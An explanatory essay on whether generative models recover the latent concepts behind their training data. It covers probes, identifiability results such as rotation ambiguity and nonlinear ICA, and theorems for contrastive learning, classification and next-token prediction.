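# Do Generative Models Recover the Concepts Behind Their Data, and Do They Use Them?

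## The claim that generative models invert the process behind their data

Generative models are neural networks that learn a probability distribution over data such as images, text or audio, and produce new examples that resemble the data. Some researchers hold that these models succeed because training leads them to recover the concepts behind the data, such as the shape and colour of an object in a picture or the topic of a text. In technical terms, they claim that a generative model inverts the process that produced its training data. Stating this exactly takes about ten terms, and a tiny artificial world is enough to introduce them.

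### A world with three settings

A short program might have three settings: shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue). It draws an object with one value of each at a random place on a 32 by 32 pixel canvas, so it can produce eight kinds of picture. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on pictures of this sort. The paper also states the inversion claim unusually directly.

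The program is a *data-generating process*, which is whatever produces the observed data, described as a function from unobserved quantities to observations. The process is $x = G(z)$, where $z$ is the settings, $x$ is the picture and $G$ is the program. Someone who receives only the pictures never observes $z$, so each entry of $z$ is a *latent variable*. A *concept* is a latent variable that people can name. The object's place on the canvas is also a latent variable, since the program picks it and the picture depends on it, though Park and colleagues leave it off their list of concepts. A photograph depends on many more latent variables, such as the lighting, and presumably on some that nobody has a word for.

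Park and colleagues add two conditions. $G$ must be invertible, meaning that no two settings give the same picture. The latent variables must also vary independently, $P(z) = \prod_i P(z_i)$, so that the colour can change without affecting the shape. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of the concepts that image generators produce too often or too rarely, also uses the invertible definition.

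A program can be designed to meet both conditions, but elsewhere they are idealisations. As Park and colleagues themselves point out, strawberries are usually red, so colour and kind of fruit do not vary independently in ordinary photographs. For text, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of invertibility, because different combinations of concepts can lead to the same words and a speaker's intent may leave no trace in a sentence.

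A generative model for the toy world receives pictures and learns to make more of them. Most of the evidence about inversion comes from two kinds of model. Diffusion models learn by removing noise, in steps that Chen sets out in *How Generative Models Generate* (2026). Take a training picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

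As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and noise replaces the picture. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$ by minimizing the squared error. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, moving to a slightly less noisy state each time.

Language models mostly learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the data. To generate text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

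Neither training objective includes $z$. The diffusion objective compares predicted noise with actual noise, and the language objective compares predicted tokens with actual tokens. If a model recovers latent variables, it does so as a by-product. Text-to-image models, however, receive a caption along with the noisy picture, and the toy models of Park and colleagues receive numbers that encode the colour and size. These models therefore already have the values and must learn from the pictures how each value affects the pixels.

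### What running the process backwards would mean

The prediction task includes a step backwards through the process $G$, even though the generator, like $G$, ends in a picture. If heavy noise has left only a faint reddish smear in one corner of the canvas, a good guess at the clean picture depends on which shape, size, colour and position probably produced the smear. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes each denoising step in this way, as extracting a representation from the noisy picture and then using it to produce a less noisy one.

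For text, Liu and colleagues write the same idea as a formula. If concepts $c$ generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$, the correct prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)$$

The factor $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the concepts given the text, so it inverts the step from concepts to text. The formula specifies the best prediction but not how a network arrives at it, which is the subject of much of the dispute about inversion.

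*Inversion*, then, means recovering the latent variables from the observations. In the ideal case, the network contains a function $f$ with $f(G(z)) = z$. But training doesn't favour storing colour in the first slot over the third, or coding red as 0 over 17, so every careful statement of inversion requires recovery only "up to" some class of transformations.

Kong and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring each learned quantity to be an invertible function of exactly one true latent variable, in any order. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, instead require the learned quantities to equal the true ones after a rotation or reflection, so a single learned number can blend colour with size. Their networks learn by matching representations of related views and don't generate pictures, but the goal is also a representation that undoes $G$. People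 who disagree about whether a model "inverts" its data may be allowing different transformations.

If $f$ exists, it shows up in the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers examine activations mainly with probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small predictor trained to read a quantity from the activations. To build one for colour, a researcher runs many pictures through the network, records the activations, fits a simple function from the activations to "red" or "blue", and tests it on pictures not used in the fitting. If it does well, colour is *decodable*. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations or to the input. For example, the researcher might add to the activations whatever distinguishes blue pictures from red ones, then see what the network draws.

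### The claim and the argument for it

Park and colleagues make the claim twice, in a milder and a stronger form. The milder form appears in their discussion of earlier work on when a model can recover latent variables. That work includes impossibility results, which show that observations do not determine the latent variables without further assumptions. Park and colleagues answer by pointing to the success of modern generative models as evidence that "these models are in fact learning to disentangle some, if not all, concepts", that is, to represent them separately.

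They make the bolder claim a paragraph later, after surveying representations that other researchers have found inside models. They write that the models are "truly inverting the data-generating process and identifying the concepts underlying it".

"Some, if not all" is a weaker claim than "truly inverting". A model that separated colour and shape but lost size would satisfy the weaker claim while only partly inverting the toy process. Liu and colleagues similarly claim that next-token prediction in language models captures "essential underlying generative factors" of text, and they support this with a theorem that has its own assumptions.

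Park and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Generative models produce combinations of concepts that were absent from their training data.
2. Researchers have found interpretable representations of concepts inside the models.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that the models have inverted the data-generating process, at least in part.

New combinations are *out-of-distribution* outputs, meaning outputs of a kind absent from training. If the training pictures include red triangles and blue circles but no blue triangles, a blue triangle is out-of-distribution, although both blue shapes and triangles appear in training. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models on synthetic pictures of four shapes in eight colours. They withheld some of the 32 pairings but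 kept every shape and every colour in the training set. When the training set included three quarters of the pairings, the models drew the right shape and colour every time for the withheld pairings.

In the same experiments, the premise held much better for new combinations of familiar values than for new values. A model trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels got the size right only about half the time for radii outside that range, and was mostly wrong from 27 pixels upwards. Some pairs of concepts were also hard to combine. When Sethi and colleagues withheld pairings of shape and number of objects, the models drew the right shape in only 10% of cases, even with three quarters of the pairings in training, and in most samples the objects touched and merged.

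The type of model matters too. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained two generators on celebrity photographs that covered only half of the possible combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. Their diffusion model produced a convincing unsmiling man with blond hair, a combination it had not seen, while a generator that predicts discrete image tokens produced a badly distorted face. So the premise is true of some models and some concepts, and the milder version of the claim requires no more than that.

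Park and colleagues cite work that found linear representations of depth, and of the distinction between object and background, in the activations of image diffusion models. Researchers have found more such representations in language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found them for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the state of the board in a network trained only on records of Othello moves. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations of relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not of rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

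Inversion is an appealing explanation for these observations because it would account for two quite different kinds of finding. Suppose a network in the toy world represents colour and shape as separate quantities and uses both to generate images. Once it can generate blue circles and red triangles, it can generate a blue triangle without learning anything new. A probe will also find colour and shape in the activations because the network represents them there.

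A network that only stored its training pictures and answered each request with the closest match would return a red triangle or a blue circle when asked for a blue triangle. In their size experiment, Sethi and colleagues compared their model with a similar rule that always answered with the nearest size from training. The model came closer to the requested size than the rule did at every radius outside the training range except one. But nearest-match retrieval is only the simplest rival explanation, and an argument to the best explanation depends on which rivals are considered. Park and colleagues at one point suggest the stronger claim that capabilities as general as those of modern models "arguably" *require* a model to internalise the process, which would leave no rival explanations to compare.

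### Present, organised, used

Kong and colleagues ask whether the representations inside generative models reflect the true concepts behind the data or are merely useful for generating it. The question is hard to answer as stated because "inverting the process" combines three claims, each stronger than the last.

The weakest version of the claim is that the information is present, meaning that a probe can read shape, size and colour from the activations. This can be true even if no part of the network corresponds to colour. For example, a network could have eight activations, one for each kind of picture in the toy world, with one activation equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A probe can read colour perfectly by adding up the four activations that stand for blue pictures. But turning a large red circle blue means moving the 1 from one activation to another, and turning a small red triangle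 blue means moving it between a different pair of activations. If small blue triangles never occurred in training, the network has no working code for them.

A stronger claim is that the network organises the information as the process does. In the program, a single setting makes an object blue, whatever its shape and size. A network with the matching organisation has some part or direction in its activations that varies only with colour, so the same shift makes both circles and triangles blue. In a well-known example from early work on word representations, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". This kind of organisation would explain new combinations, but the mere presence of the information would not, as the network with eight slots illustrates.

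The strongest claim is that the model uses this organised representation to generate its response. The word "organised" is necessary because a network could also use its eight slots, and that would not count as inverting the process. A representation is *used* if it helps cause the response, and *inert* if a probe can decode it but it has no causal role in the response.

The weakest claim can be true of a model when the strongest is false. For example, a diffusion model partway through denoising a picture of a large circle might have two activations, $a$ and $b$, that are both high for large objects and low for small ones. The later layers set the circle's radius from $a$, and the weights leading out of $b$ are all zero. A probe on $b$ can still read the size without error. But lowering $b$ to its value for small objects doesn't change the finished picture, while lowering $a$ in the same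 way makes the circle smaller.

Something like $b$ can arise in an ordinary network. The object's size is visible in the picture, so many quantities that a network computes from the picture will vary with size, whether or not any later layer depends on them. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, warn that in language models, too, a probe may decode a feature that the model does not rely on. They cite an earlier experiment that tested for reliance directly by locating the direction in the activations that carried a feature, removing it, and measuring how much the model's performance changed.

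Using a concept is also different from producing the right picture on request. Park and colleagues say that a model trained on blue circles has the *capability* to alter colour if any method of prompting or intervention can make it produce circles of another colour. *Naive prompting*, or asking with the same kind of input as in training, is only one such method. They report a phase of training in which naive prompting still fails on a new combination but interventions already succeed.

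## Why data alone do not fix the latent variables

The impossibility results that Park and colleagues mention show only that, without further assumptions, a model can reproduce the distribution of its training data perfectly without having recovered the latent variables behind the data. This is possible because different sets of latent variables can produce exactly the same data.

### A formal definition of inversion

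Let $f$ be the function that turns an observation $x = G(z)$ into a network's representation of it. Choose a class of transformations to tolerate. Then $f$ has inverted $G$ up to that class if the class contains a transformation $h$ with

$$f(G(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The same $h$ must work for every $z$. The usual classes run roughly from strict to loose:

| Tolerated transformations | Example of a code for (size, colour) | What the code preserves |
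|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling single variables | (3 × colour, −2 × size) | Each number tracks one variable, and equal steps stay equal |
| Reordering, and any invertible function of a single variable | (colour³, size³) | Each number tracks one variable, but the spacing can change |
| Any invertible linear map | (size + colour, size − colour) | A given change in colour always shifts the code in the same way, but each number can blend variables |
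| Any invertible map | (size, colour + size²) | Different settings have different codes |

The second and third classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Kong and colleagues require the second class. Klindt and colleagues allow rotations and reflections, which are a special case of the third class and also preserve distances.

The last class rules out very little. If no two settings give the same picture, $G$ is invertible, so a network that merely copies the pixels counts as inverting the process, with $h = G$. So does the network with eight slots, one for each kind of picture in the toy world. Inversion up to any invertible map therefore means only that the information is present. Claiming that a network organises the information as the process does requires a stricter class.

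Inversion is a property of one network. Identifiability is a property of a set of assumptions about the process. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a probabilistic model identifiable if two different values of its parameters never give the same distribution of observations:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

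They illustrate a failure with a simulated coin. The computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so the coin lands heads about 84% of the time both when $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and when $\mu = \sigma = 2$. Someone who watches a billion flips can work out the ratio, but not $\mu$ or $\sigma$ individually.

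*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the definition of identifiability for latent variables. Two processes that give the same distribution of observations may differ, but only within a tolerated class of ambiguities. If a process is identifiable in this sense, any model that meets the same assumptions and fits the data perfectly inverts the process up to those ambiguities. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible value of its objective. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) makes the training assumption explicit. Because the guarantee already assumes both, more images and better training do not resolve the remaining ambiguity when identifiability fails.

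### The rotation example

Suppose the toy program draws objects whose size $z_1$ and colour $z_2$ vary continuously. Both are independent standard normal variables, which means that their values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An object with $z_1 = 1$ is one standard deviation larger than average, and an object with $z_2 = 1$ is one standard deviation bluer than average. Now describe the same objects with two other variables:

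$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The large blue object at $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1.41, 0)$. Large blue objects have high values of $u_1$ and small red ones have low values, while $u_2$ runs from large red objects to small blue ones.

The new pair has the same distribution as the old one. The joint density of size and colour is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

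which depends only on the distance from the origin. The new description leaves that distance alone:

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2 + (z_2 - z_1)^2}{2} = z_1^2 + z_2^2$$

The map from $z$ to $u$ rotates the plane by 45 degrees without stretching it, so the density of $(u_1, u_2)$ has the same formula as the density of $(z_1, z_2)$, with $u$ in place of $z$. That formula is a product of two standard normal densities, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normal variables.

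A second program can start from the new pair and undo the rotation before it draws:

$$G'(u_1, u_2) = G\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Given $(1.41, 0)$, it computes $(1, 1)$ and draws the same large blue object. The two programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of unlabelled pictures is evidence for one over the other. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023), a theoretical paper on recovering latent variables, explains that other angles work too, so there are infinitely many possible pairs.

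Size is a mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$, since $z_1 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, just as $u_1$ and $u_2$ are mixtures of size and colour. People may have good reasons to consider size and colour more natural, but they cannot get those reasons from the pictures alone.

Statisticians have known this problem for decades from factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. They call it factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti point out that two families of generative models, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, have the same problem because they assume normally distributed latent variables.

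So far the problem is limited, because a network that stores $u_1$ and $u_2$ has still inverted the process up to a linear map. The network has no single number for colour, but a linear probe can read colour as $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the same shift in the activations makes any object bluer.

### Beyond rotations

The rotation works because the two-dimensional bell curve is round. If size and colour were uniformly distributed between fixed limits, the pairs would fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, $u_1$ is at its maximum and $u_2$ has only one possible value, so the new variables are no longer independent. Anyone who knew that the true variables were independent could rule out the new ones.

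When the process that generates the data is linear, *independent component analysis* recovers independent latent variables up to order and scale, provided that no more than one of them is normally distributed. This technique separates mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones.

A program that draws pictures is not linear, however, and for nonlinear processes independence settles very little. The mathematician Georges Darmois gave a construction in 1952 that shows why. Take people's heights and weights. Let $y_1$ be a person's height percentile, and let $y_2$ be the person's weight percentile among people of the same height:

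$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

At every height, $y_2$ takes all values from 0 to 1 equally often, so it is independent of $y_1$. Together the two numbers determine the height and the weight. But starting with weight gives a different pair with the same properties, and neither pair has to be related to the causes of height and weight, such as diet.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the construction. They proved that if the function mixing the latent variables is unrestricted, infinitely many sets of independent variables explain the same data, and these sets differ in more than trivial ways like order and scale. A textbook by Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), *Independent Component Analysis*, shows that applying a linear transformation to the data before starting the construction easily gives more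 solutions. In general, no simple transformation turns these back into the earlier solution. However, Hyvärinen and Pajunen also proved that with two variables and a mixing function that preserves angles, plus some other assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation.

Twenty years later, researchers faced the same question when they studied *disentangled* representations, in which a change in one latent variable changes only one number in the network's code. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible ways to replace them with new variables that have the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere. So if a network's code is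 perfectly disentangled for one process, there is another process that generates the same data and for which that code is completely entangled. A method that receives only the data cannot produce a code that is disentangled for both processes.

Gresele and colleagues describe a way to produce such replacements using rotations. They convert each variable to its percentile and then to the matching value on a bell curve, rotate the resulting values, and convert back. If size and colour are uniform between 0 and 1, an object at $(0.84, 0.84)$ has bell-curve values $(1, 1)$, which rotate to $(1.41, 0)$ and convert back to $(0.92, 0.50)$.

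This scrambling does more damage than a plain rotation, because no single direction in the code stands for colour any more. When the colour rises from 0.50 to 0.84, the code moves by $(0.26, 0.26)$ for an object of medium size, 0.50, but by $(0.16, 0.26)$ for a large object, 0.84. The network would therefore fail the linear standard as well. Yet its code has the same distribution as the original variables, and a suitable generator produces the same pictures from it.

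The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers continuous variables, but the toy world with eight kinds of picture has a version of the problem that one can count. Suppose the program draws all eight equally often, and ignore position. Replace colour with a variable called "match", which is 1 for blue circles and red triangles and 0 for red circles and blue triangles. Shape, size and match are independent, each takes its two values equally often, and together they determine the picture. There are $8!$ ways to assign three two-valued settings to eight pictures. Counting reordered and renamed settings as the same leaves

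$$\frac{8!}{3! \times 2^3} = 840$$

descriptions that fit the data equally well. Shape, size and colour is one of them.

The latent variables behind ordinary photographs are not independent, but dropping the assumption of independence does not make them identifiable from the data alone. Gresele and colleagues note that for separately drawn observations, no assumption about the overall distribution of the latent variables is enough to identify them, whether or not they are independent. Even someone who knew exactly how often strawberries are red could not identify the variables from the photographs without knowing more about the process that generated them.

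### An experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does. To measure this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, in which one network compresses a picture into a few numbers, here ten, and another rebuilds the picture from them. They compared six methods that add a term to the training objective to encourage disentangled codes. They ran each method on seven data sets of simple pictures with known latent variables, using six strengths of the added term and, for each strength, 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. They then scored how well each model had separated the latent variables.

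On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Two models with the same architecture, objective and data could therefore learn quite different codes. One would expect this if the data did not determine the code, but results can also differ between seeds because one run trained less successfully than another.

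The researchers also could not find a reliable way to pick the good models without knowing the true latent variables. For example, a model's accuracy in rebuilding its pictures was not a useful guide. They also tried reusing the settings that had worked best in one case. With the same data set and score but a new seed, these settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. That figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, not much better than chance, when the score was also different. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study with more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, reached the same conclusions.

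The experiment included no diffusion or language models, and it mostly measured inversion by a strict standard. One score, for instance, takes the two of the ten numbers that are most informative about a latent variable and compares how informative they are. A network that stored $u_1$ and $u_2$ would do badly on it, although a linear probe could read both size and colour. So the results are strong evidence that these methods don't reliably give each concept its own number, but weaker evidence about whether the networks recovered the concepts up to a linear map.

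### When one observation has several explanations

In the examples so far, someone who knew $G$ could work out the latent variables from a single picture, but the pictures did not reveal $G$. If the process is many-to-one or random, even someone who knows $G$ may be unable to work out the latent variables from a picture.

A program that draws balls of different sizes at varying distances from the camera, on an empty background, can produce the same picture from a small ball nearby and a large ball far away. No function $f$ can return the true size for both, since its input is the same each time. At best, it can recover what the picture determines, roughly the ratio of size to distance, much as only $\mu/\sigma$ can be recovered from the simulated coin.

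For the size itself, the most that a network can recover is a probability distribution over the possibilities. Bayes' rule gives it:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(x \mid z')\,p(z')}$$

(For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum.) If small nearby balls are three times as common in the training data as large distant ones, and both are equally likely to produce the picture, the right answer is a 75% chance of a small ball and a 25% chance of a large one. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja observe that this distribution contains all the relevant information about the latent variables. But it depends on $p(z)$, so the correct answer for the same picture changes if large distant balls become more common.

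Random noise has a similar effect. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti note that when the data are noisy, knowing the mixing process is not enough to recover the latent variables, because nobody can remove the noise completely. They suggest that identifiability could then mean recovering the distribution $p(z \mid x)$ in a suitable sense. The same holds for a diffusion model given a reddish smear, and for a language model given "She waited by the bank", where the bank could be a building or the side of a river. Researchers call such a distribution a belief state when the model has to revise it as more of the text arrives.

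Inferring a distribution instead of a single value doesn't remove the rotation problem. If a blurred picture is consistent with values of size and colour scattered around $(1, 1)$, the corresponding values in the rotated description are scattered around $(1.41, 0)$. Both descriptions account for the picture equally well, so a network can at best recover the distribution up to a class of transformations.

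### Whether success in practice answers the theorems

Park and colleagues may well be right that modern models separate many concepts, and the theorems don't contradict this. The theorems compare models that fit the data equally well, but don't determine which one training will reach, so a network could still learn size and colour as its latent variables. Locatello and colleagues write that their theorem does not make separating concepts impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit.

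Some kinds of success are better evidence than others that a model has recovered the concepts behind its data. Realistic pictures are no evidence that a model has size and colour rather than $u_1$ and $u_2$, because $G$ and $G'$ draw identical ones. New combinations are better evidence, because a model that never draws a blue triangle fits a training set without blue triangles perfectly well. The models of Sethi and colleagues drew pairings of shape and colour that were missing from training, so something besides the fit to the data must have caused them to do so.

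That something could be the architecture, the training procedure, labels or the variety of tasks in training. *Inductive bias* is the machine-learning term for whatever makes a method favour one solution over others that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues stress that the bias has to suit both the model and the data. It must lead the model to particular solutions, and the data must be structured so that those solutions are the true ones. A network that favours simple codes will recover shape, size and colour only if, of the 840 descriptions of the toy world, that one is also the simplest for the network.

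Labels change the problem most directly, since the theorems concern unlabelled data. Park and colleagues give their toy models colour and size values, which rule out the rotated program because a request for size 1 and colour 1 has to produce the large blue object. But the object's position has no label in those experiments, and even for colour the label fixes only what the network should draw, not how it codes colour between its layers. Mathematicians have also proved that recovery is possible under other assumptions, such as known changes over time or limits on the form of $G$.

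Agreement between separately trained models cannot replace such assumptions, because two networks with the same inductive bias can agree by learning the same wrong variables. Reizinger and colleagues cite a proof that different models trained to pick out the right answer from a set of alternatives learn the same representation up to a linear map. They point out that the proof relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true latent variables.

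## Assumptions under which training recovers the latent variables

The impossibility results apply to unpaired, unlabeled observations. Many training methods use additional information, such as pairs of related pictures or labels for what a picture shows. Several theorems prove that this information lets a network recover the latent variables if the data-generating process has a particular form and training reaches the best possible result.

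### Pairs of related pictures

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for related pictures, such as two views of the same object, and dissimilar for unrelated ones. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that this training is enough to invert $G$ when the data-generating process meets certain conditions.

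Their process starts from latent variables whose squares add up to 1, so $z$ is a point on a sphere, or on a circle if there are only two variables. Every point is equally likely. To produce a related picture, the process picks a second point $\tilde z$ with probability density

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z \cdot \tilde z}$$

The dot product $z \cdot \tilde z$ multiplies the matching entries of the two points and adds up the results. It is largest when the points coincide, so the second point tends to lie near the first, and nearer when $\kappa$ is larger. The second point follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. $G$, which must be invertible, then turns each point into a picture.

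Write $h(z) = f(G(z))$ for the encoder's output as a function of the latent variables. Zimmermann and colleagues show that, with an unlimited supply of unrelated pictures for comparison, the contrastive objective is lowest when

$$h(z) \cdot h(\tilde z) = r^2\, z \cdot \tilde z$$

for every pair of points, where $r$ is a constant. Dot products determine all lengths and angles, so $h$ can only rotate, reflect and rescale the sphere. The scrambled codes that are possible when pictures arrive singly violate this equation, because they change some distances more than others. A rotation satisfies it, so the encoder may still store blends of size and colour.

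Another theorem in the same paper rules out rotations, leaving only the order, sign and scale of the variables undetermined. It applies when the latent variables fill a box and the probability of a related point depends on, for example, the sum of the absolute differences between the two points' entries. In two dimensions, the points at a given distance from $z$ form a diamond. Rotating the diamond by 45 degrees makes it a square, so an encoder that stored the rotated variables would fit the pairs badly.

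Training recovers the latent variables only if its objective uses the same measure of distance as the process that generated the data. In video, few latent variables change much between nearby frames, and absolute differences suit such changes. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on outlines of pedestrians from traffic videos, with frames 0.05 seconds apart. An encoder trained with absolute differences reached an average correlation of 77% with the true variables, against 58% for one that assumed the changes follow a bell curve.

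### Labels

Reizinger and colleagues extended this line of argument to ordinary classification, in which a network learns to name the class of each picture. They keep the sphere, but now each class $c$ has its own point $v_c$ on it, and the members of the class cluster around that point:

$$p(z \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}$$

For example, the point for strawberries might correspond to small and red, with individual strawberries scattered around it. All classes are equally common. $G$ is again invertible, and also continuous. The encoder produces as many numbers as there are latent variables, and a final linear layer gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h(z)$.

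The network converts its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Training minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Taking logarithms of both gives

$$w_c \cdot h(z) - \log \sum_k e^{w_k \cdot h(z)} = \kappa\, v_c \cdot z - \log \sum_k e^{\kappa\, v_k \cdot z}$$

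The two sums look awkward, but for a given picture they are the same for every class. Subtracting the equation for one class, say class 0, from the others removes them:

$$(w_c - w_0) \cdot h(z) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_0) \cdot z$$

With $d$ latent variables, $d$ classes besides class 0 give $d$ equations. Let $W$ be the matrix with rows $w_c - w_0$ and $V$ the matrix with rows $v_c - v_0$. Then

$$W h(z) = \kappa V z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(z) = \kappa W^{-1} V z$$

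$V$ is invertible if the class points do not all lie in one hyperplane. $W$ must then be invertible too, because otherwise $Wh(z)$ could not take values in all $d$ directions, as the right-hand side of the first equation does. Neither matrix depends on the picture, so the encoder's output is a linear function of the latent variables.

Two latent variables and three classes are enough for an example. Let $\kappa = 1$, and suppose that training has produced the weights in the fourth column:

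| Class | Class point $v_c$ | $v_c \cdot z$ | Learned weights $w_c$ | Score $w_c \cdot h(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | $z_1$ | (1, 1) | $h_1 + h_2$ |
| B | (0, 1) | $z_2$ | (1, 0) | $h_1$ |
| C | (−1, 0) | $-z_1$ | (0, 0) | 0 |

Subtracting class C from the other two leaves

$$h_1 + h_2 = 2z_1, \qquad h_1 = z_1 + z_2$$

and therefore $h_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $h_2 = z_1 - z_2$. At the point $z = (0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder outputs $(1.4, -0.2)$ and the scores are 1.2, 1.4 and 0. The true values in the third column are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6, which are all lower by 0.6. Both sets give the probabilities 40%, 48% and 12%. Each of the network's two numbers blends the latent variables, but a linear probe can separate them, since $z_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/2$ and $z_2 = (h_1 - h_2)/2$. Different learned weights would have led to a different blend.

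If only classes A and C existed, the only equation would be $h_1 + h_2 = 2z_1$, and the network could discard $z_2$ and still classify as well as possible. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough to invert the process, where "almost" excludes tasks like this one. The labels don't need to mean anything to people. The theorem also covers training in which every picture is its own class and altered copies of it share its label.

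In a test of the theorem on simulated data with 5 latent variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the encoder's output explained 99.8% of the variance in the true latent variables. Another test used networks trained to name the category of the object in simple pictures from DisLib, a collection of data sets with known latent variables. Linear probes were then fitted to these networks to predict variables other than category. In one data set, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the object's true size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a probe on the raw pixels.

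The theorem can't explain some of these successes. In the DisLib data set dSprites, every shape occurs at every position, so position doesn't help identify the shape, just as $z_2$ doesn't help tell A from C. The theorem therefore gives no reason for the classifier to keep position. Yet a probe on one of the trained networks predicted position with a correlation of 0.99. The raw pixels already gave 0.92, so the network may simply have passed on information that was in the image.

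The last test used two networks trained on photographs and ImageNet-X, a data set in which people labeled how the photographs vary. Linear probes predicted most of these factors better than chance. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are probably not the true latent variables, and probes could predict some factors, such as "darker" and "brighter", even from the raw pixels or an untrained network. The results are evidence that the trained networks contain information about the factors, but not that training inverted the process that generated the data.

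### Next-token prediction

A language model's last step has the same form as a classifier's, with tokens in place of classes. Let $f(x)$ be the model's final activations after the text $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the list of output weights for token $y$. The model gives $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}$. Subtracting the equation for a reference token $y_0$ gives

$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}$$

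If enough tokens have sufficiently different weights, we can solve these equations for $f(x)$ as a linear function of the log-ratios on the right. Two language models with the same next-token probabilities then have final activations that differ only by an invertible linear map. *All or None* (2024) examines what such models have in common. Any property that invertible linear maps preserve holds in all of them or in none. One such property is that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

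Concepts appear nowhere in the equation, so connecting the activations to them requires an assumption about how concepts give rise to text. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu and colleagues assume discrete concepts that generate both the text so far and the next token. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, use the same kind of process and derive

$$f(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b$$

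Here $\ell(x)$ lists the log probability of every possible value of every concept, given the text. If a sentence is 90% likely to be about the past and 10% likely to be about the present, the entries for tense are $\log 0.9 = -0.11$ and $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. So the activations reflect a probability distribution over the concepts, not just a best guess.

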